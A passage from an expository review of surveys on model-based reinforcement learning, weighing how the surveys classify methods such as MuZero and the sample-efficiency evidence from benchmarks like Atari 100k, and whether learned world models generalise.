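Moerland and colleagues also handle MuZero better, because they separate three questions that the label "end-to-end" combines: whether the model predicts future states or only future values, whether planning takes place inside the network during training, and whether the network learns the planning procedure itself. MuZero's model predicts values (a "value-equivalent" model, in their terms), and its planning is explicit tree search. They describe the Value Prediction Network the same way, except that its search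 is simpler, so they place the two methods side by side.

A Value Iteration Network also has a value-equivalent model, but it plans inside the network. It does not learn how to plan, because value iteration is a fixed procedure. TreeQN, a network shaped like a search tree, learns both its model and part of the planning procedure, which is how to combine the values from different branches. Plaat and colleagues place MuZero, Value Iteration Networks and TreeQN in the same cell.

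Plaat, Kosters and Preuss's grid is easier to remember and keeps attention on model accuracy. Moerland and colleagues' questions are more useful for deciding whether a particular system learns to plan.

### The textbook and other citations

The clearest reuse of the 2023 scheme is in Plaat's own 2022 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its fifth chapter cites the July 2021 preprint by Plaat, Kosters and Preuss as the source of both its grouping of methods and its overview table. The table has the same 25 methods as the 2023 article plus one more. It keeps the double label "e2e/MCTS" for MuZero and lists SimPLe under rollouts.

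Plaat's textbook chapter, however, simplifies the scheme for students. It has four approaches instead of six, because it combines probabilistic inference with ensembles under "modeling uncertainty" and treats rollouts and model-predictive control together. These mergers are sensible, since Gaussian processes and ensembles both estimate where a model is unreliable, and the 2023 article calls model-predictive control a refinement of short rollouts. The textbook also gives AlphaZero a prominent place again, in a separate chapter on two-player games, much as the 2020 survey put methods with given rules in their own category.

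Plaat wrote in the preface to his textbook that work on the surveys and the book overlapped, and some passages are nearly identical. The textbook therefore shows that Plaat found the classification useful for teaching, but not that other researchers adopted it.

There is little evidence of wider influence, and citation counts are easy to misread. The work exists as two preprints and a journal article, and the 2020 preprint circulates under two titles, so a database may split the citations across several records or merge them. A citation of a 2020 or 2023 Leiden survey on model-based reinforcement learning may instead refer to the one by Moerland and colleagues, which Plaat, Kosters and Preuss cite as related work.

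## Do model-based methods reach the same accuracy with fewer samples?

In their 2023 article, Plaat and colleagues conclude from the papers they survey that model-based methods on high-dimensional problems "approach an accuracy as high as model-free baselines" with substantially fewer environment samples. "Accuracy" here means how well the policy performs, not how well the model predicts. They add that some methods need a lot of computing time, and that results vary widely between tasks and depend heavily on training settings. Researchers also test on different tasks, which makes their papers hard to compare.

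Plaat and colleagues go further and conclude that the methods overcome the difficulties of overfitting. To support that conclusion, a single experiment would have to show good performance with few samples on high-dimensional input. For a fair comparison, it would also have to include a model-free method tuned for the same small number of samples.

### A benchmark without images

For a fair comparison, Plaat and colleagues rely on *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and colleagues, 2019), which tested 11 model-based and 4 model-free methods on 18 simulated control tasks. According to the 2023 article, the study showed that ensembles and model-predictive control do well in typically 200,000 steps, compared with 1 million for model-free methods.

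Wang and colleagues ran all the methods, both model-based and model-free, for 200,000 steps, and at that budget the two groups were almost evenly matched. They also ran methods for 1 million steps on four of the tasks. There the model-based methods levelled off well below the model-free ones, except on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, where the gap was small. So the study doesn't show a fivefold saving in samples, and it suggests that model-free methods do better when samples are plentiful.

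The tasks also gave the agent a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, instead of images, so the study can't support a conclusion about high-dimensional problems.

### Atari and simulated robots from images

SimPLe, which trains its policy inside a model that predicts video frames, is a better test. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), the agent first collected some data by acting at random, then went through 15 rounds of playing 6,400 real steps, retraining the model and training the policy inside it. For each of 26 games, this came to about 100,000 real steps, or two hours of play, plus 15.2 million simulated steps. Researchers now use the same games and the same number of real steps as a standard test called Atari 100k.

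Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, a model-free agent that combines several improvements to DQN. On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many samples to reach SimPLe's score, and on Freeway more than ten times as many. But they had tuned Rainbow for 1 million steps. Other researchers then retuned it for the small budget, and the final version of the SimPLe paper reports a tie, with each method ahead on 13 games. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) notes that SimPLe's scores were also mostly lower than those of the best model-free methods. SimPLe learned from images with few samples, but it didn't reach high accuracy.

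Plaat and colleagues present DreamerV2, Dreamer's successor, as the first model-based method to reach human-level performance on 55 Atari games, but they don't say how many samples it used. It trained on 200 million frames per game, which is 50 million agent steps, or 500 times as many as SimPLe used. Rainbow's standard results also used 200 million frames, so DreamerV2 is evidence that model-based methods can reach high accuracy, but not that they need fewer samples. MuZero's highest Atari scores took 20 billion frames per game.

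Of the survey's results, the original Dreamer's comes closest to meeting all the conditions and best supports the survey's conclusion. Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input. After 5 million steps its average score was 823, slightly above the 786 that D4PG, a strong model-free method, had reached after 100 million. As with SimPLe, the comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because a model-free method tuned for 5 million steps might have come closer to Dreamer's score.

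### Fewer samples can take longer

Using fewer samples saves time only if the samples are slow to collect. Suppose each real step takes 0.1 seconds. An agent that takes a million steps without planning then needs 27.8 hours, and a model-based agent that takes 200,000 steps needs 5.6 hours, not counting planning. If the model-based agent plans for 0.5 seconds before each step, its total rises to 33.3 hours. The two agents would finish at the same time if planning took 0.4 seconds per step.

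A robot arm might need 2 seconds per step, because someone has to put the objects back. The million steps would then take 556 hours, while the 200,000 steps with half a second of planning each would take 139. The planner is therefore a very good choice here, although it was a poor one in the first case.

These figures leave out the time needed to train the networks, which can be considerable. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) timed two methods that train a policy inside a learned model, using one graphics card and the Atari game Ms. Pacman. DreamerV3, the next version of Dreamer, took 115 minutes and STORM took 170. The 100,000 steps they learned from equal slightly under two hours of play at normal speed, and an emulator can run much faster, so saving samples on Atari doesn't save much time.

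### Replay as a kind of model

Plaat and colleagues argue for models partly on the premise that a model-free method uses each sample only once. But model-free methods such as DQN replay stored samples, and in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) treat the store itself as a limited kind of model.

They describe a single loop, much like Dyna's, that covers both learned models and experience replay. Between real steps, the agent makes extra updates using samples from a learned model in Dyna or from the replay buffer in DQN. In either case, the agent can use more computation per real sample by making more of these updates.

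If a learned model reproduces every recorded sample perfectly, and the agent queries it only about recorded states and actions, then each imagined sample is a copy of a stored one. The model therefore adds nothing to replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that a model with errors should probably do no better. They expected a replay method to match or beat any method that uses its model only to generate imagined samples from states the agent has visited.

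SimPLe comes close to that description, and van Hasselt and colleagues were among those who retuned Rainbow to compare the two. Their Rainbow scored higher than SimPLe with less experience and less computation. It trained on 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe trained on 15.2 million imagined ones, according to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets*. Rainbow had about 100,000 real steps, so it used each sample about 30 times on average. Kaiser and colleagues reply that the comparison used the scores from their first preprint, which they later improved. The 13–13 tie makes it hard to say that replay is better, but the premise that a model-free method uses each sample only once is wrong.

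Unlike replay, a learned model still lets the agent plan ahead from its current state, even if it has never been in exactly that state before. Van Hasselt and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with four rooms, where the agent searched ahead with a learned model before each move. Deeper searches reduced the number of steps it needed to complete 100 episodes. Model errors may also do less harm in planning than in imagined training data. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it, fails, and gets a real sample that corrects the model.

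A model can also run backwards, predicting which state and action might have led to the current one. An error in a forward model makes the agent give a real state a false value, whereas an error in a backward model usually gives the false value to an imaginary state that the agent may never reach. In the four-rooms environment, backward planning learned faster than forward planning and initially kept up with replay, but later did slightly worse than replay.

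### Equal budgets since 2021

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, is stronger evidence against the replay argument. It adapts MuZero to learn from few samples and searches ahead from the current state, which replay cannot do. On Atari 100k, it learned from images with the same number of samples as Rainbow, and its mean and median scores were both above human level. Plaat and colleagues mention it only in passing, as an effort to make MuZero more efficient, although it supports their conclusion better than the benchmark they rely on.

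Model-free methods then caught up. In 2023 Schwarzer and colleagues presented BBF, a replay-based agent with a much larger network than its predecessors. It also exceeded human performance on Atari 100k. Model-based methods need far fewer samples than the model-free methods of 2015 to 2018, but it is much less clear that they need fewer than model-free methods designed to learn from few samples.

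More recent studies mostly compare model-based methods with one another. In *Simulus*, Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the following Atari 100k results for five agents that train their policies inside a learned model. A score of 0% is random play and 100% is the human reference score. The interquartile mean is the average of the results without the best and worst quarters.

| Method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human level |
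|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 112.4% | 48.5% | 48.7% | 9 of 26 |
| STORM | 122.2% | 42.5% | 56.1% | 9 of 26 |
| REM | 122.2% | 28.0% | 67.3% | 12 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 145.9% | 37.3% | 64.1% | 11 of 26 |
| Simulus | 164.5% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 13 of 26 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few games have very high scores. In Boxing, Simulus scores about 780%, while in Private Eye it gets 100 points, against 25 for random play and almost 70,000 for the human. Simulus's median and interquartile mean are both about twice those of DreamerV3. Cohen and colleagues leave out methods that search before each action, such as EfficientZero, and their Atari table has no model-free methods. The table therefore shows progress among learned models, but not whether a model is needed.

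A high mean can also come from very few games. Mete and colleagues changed DreamerV3's training so that the model leans slightly towards predicting high rewards, which encourages the agent to explore. The mean score rose from 97.45% to 152.68%, but two of the 26 games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97% of the gain. In Krull the improvement came from a minority of runs, since the median run scored 7,215 with the change and 8,955 without it. The change was designed for games where rewards are rare, and it did help in some of them, such as Private Eye.

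The two studies report very different scores for DreamerV3 at the same budget. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it scores 18.4 in Cohen and colleagues' table and −5.6 in Mete and colleagues' table. In Up N Down, it scores 7,567 and 24,954, respectively. Because scores for the same method differ this much, a small lead in such tables is little evidence that one method is better than another.

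*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) avoids learning a model by giving OpenAI's coding agent Codex the source code of simulated environments, including grid worlds and StarCraft battles. Codex read the code, wrote a program to choose the actions, and revised it after trial runs. These programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far fewer environment samples. But the source code contains the transition and reward functions, so Codex, like AlphaZero, was given the rules. It also started with its language model's prior knowledge. The result is a good reason not to learn a model of a simulator whose code is available, but it doesn't help with tasks such as a robot folding cloth, where there is no such code to read.

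### Do the models generalise?

Plaat and colleagues also make a claim they consider perhaps more important, that a learned model is useful beyond the problem it was trained on. They compare a model-free agent to someone who learns how to respond to a difficult boss, and a model-based agent to someone who gets to know the boss.

A transition model should transfer well to new goals in the same environment, and less well to environments that behave differently. Suppose the reward in the earlier corridor moves from G, at the right end, to A, at the left. The values of the old policy are now useless, but the transition model is still correct, because a step left from B still leads to A. Once the agent knows where the new reward is, it can plan a new route without relearning the corridor. If the floor becomes slippery instead, the model is wrong and the agent needs new samples.

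Plan2Explore, which the survey cites for transfer, handles the easier case, in which the environment stays the same and the rewards change. It first explores without a task, seeking out situations where an ensemble's predictions disagree, and then adapts to particular tasks with little or no further experience. This is useful transfer, but it doesn't show that a model of one environment works in another.

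Plaat and colleagues also point to MuZero, whose learning method works across games as different as Go, chess and those on Atari. However, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so no single model works across them. MuZero's model may even transfer less well than most, because it learns to predict rewards, values and moves for one goal and can ignore everything else.

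There is a more general obstacle, which Mete and colleagues take from control theory. If an agent keeps fitting a model to its own data and acting on the best policy for that model, it may settle on a policy $\pi$ and a learned model $\hat{T}$ that satisfy

$$\hat{T}_{\pi(s)}(s,s') = T_{\pi(s)}(s,s') \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } s',$$

where $T$ is the true transition function. The model is correct for the actions that the policy takes, but nothing guarantees that it is correct for any others. An agent that always steps right in the corridor can have a perfect model of stepping right and a false one of stepping left. It never collects the sample that would reveal the mistake, and when the reward moves to A, the model misleads it.

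In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found a similar limit in MuZero. The learned model was poor at evaluating policies unlike those it had trained on. MuZero's search worked partly because the network's move probabilities kept it close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate, so good play is weak evidence that the model generalises.

Exploration can reduce the problem. Simulus gives the agent a bonus for reaching states where its four prediction networks disagree, so the agent collects data where the model is uncertain. Although this exploration uses part of a budget of only 100,000 steps, performance fell considerably when Cohen and colleagues removed the bonus in tests on eight Atari games and eight control tasks. A more widely accurate model helped even on the task at hand, though they did not test whether it also transferred to new tasks.

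### The research agenda

Plaat and colleagues close with a five-item research agenda, and later work has advanced some of it. They first ask for reproducible results, standard benchmarks and less sensitivity to settings. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for all its tasks, and Atari 100k gives researchers a common sample budget. The conflicting DreamerV3 scores show that reproducibility still needs work.

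They also ask for more efficient end-to-end planning that works on larger problems. EfficientZero made MuZero's approach far more sample-efficient, but its tree search is still hand-written. Mete and colleagues note that such methods often outperform those that only train a policy in imagination, but they need more computation.

The third proposal is to integrate latent models with end-to-end planning. Simulus instead trains its image encoder, transition model and policy separately. Cohen and colleagues argue that training the encoder and transition model together makes their objectives interfere with each other, although they tested this on only four games, with one run each.

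Simulus makes more progress on the fourth item, simpler latent models that work across applications. The same design handles images, joint readings and symbolic maps, and matches DreamerV3 on most of the continuous control tasks. But those tasks used lists of numbers, and Plaat and colleagues had asked for higher-dimensional continuous problems. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that building such an agent still takes considerable expertise.

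These newer studies contribute least to the last item, using learned models for transfer, because Cohen and colleagues and Mete and colleagues both train a new agent from scratch for every game.
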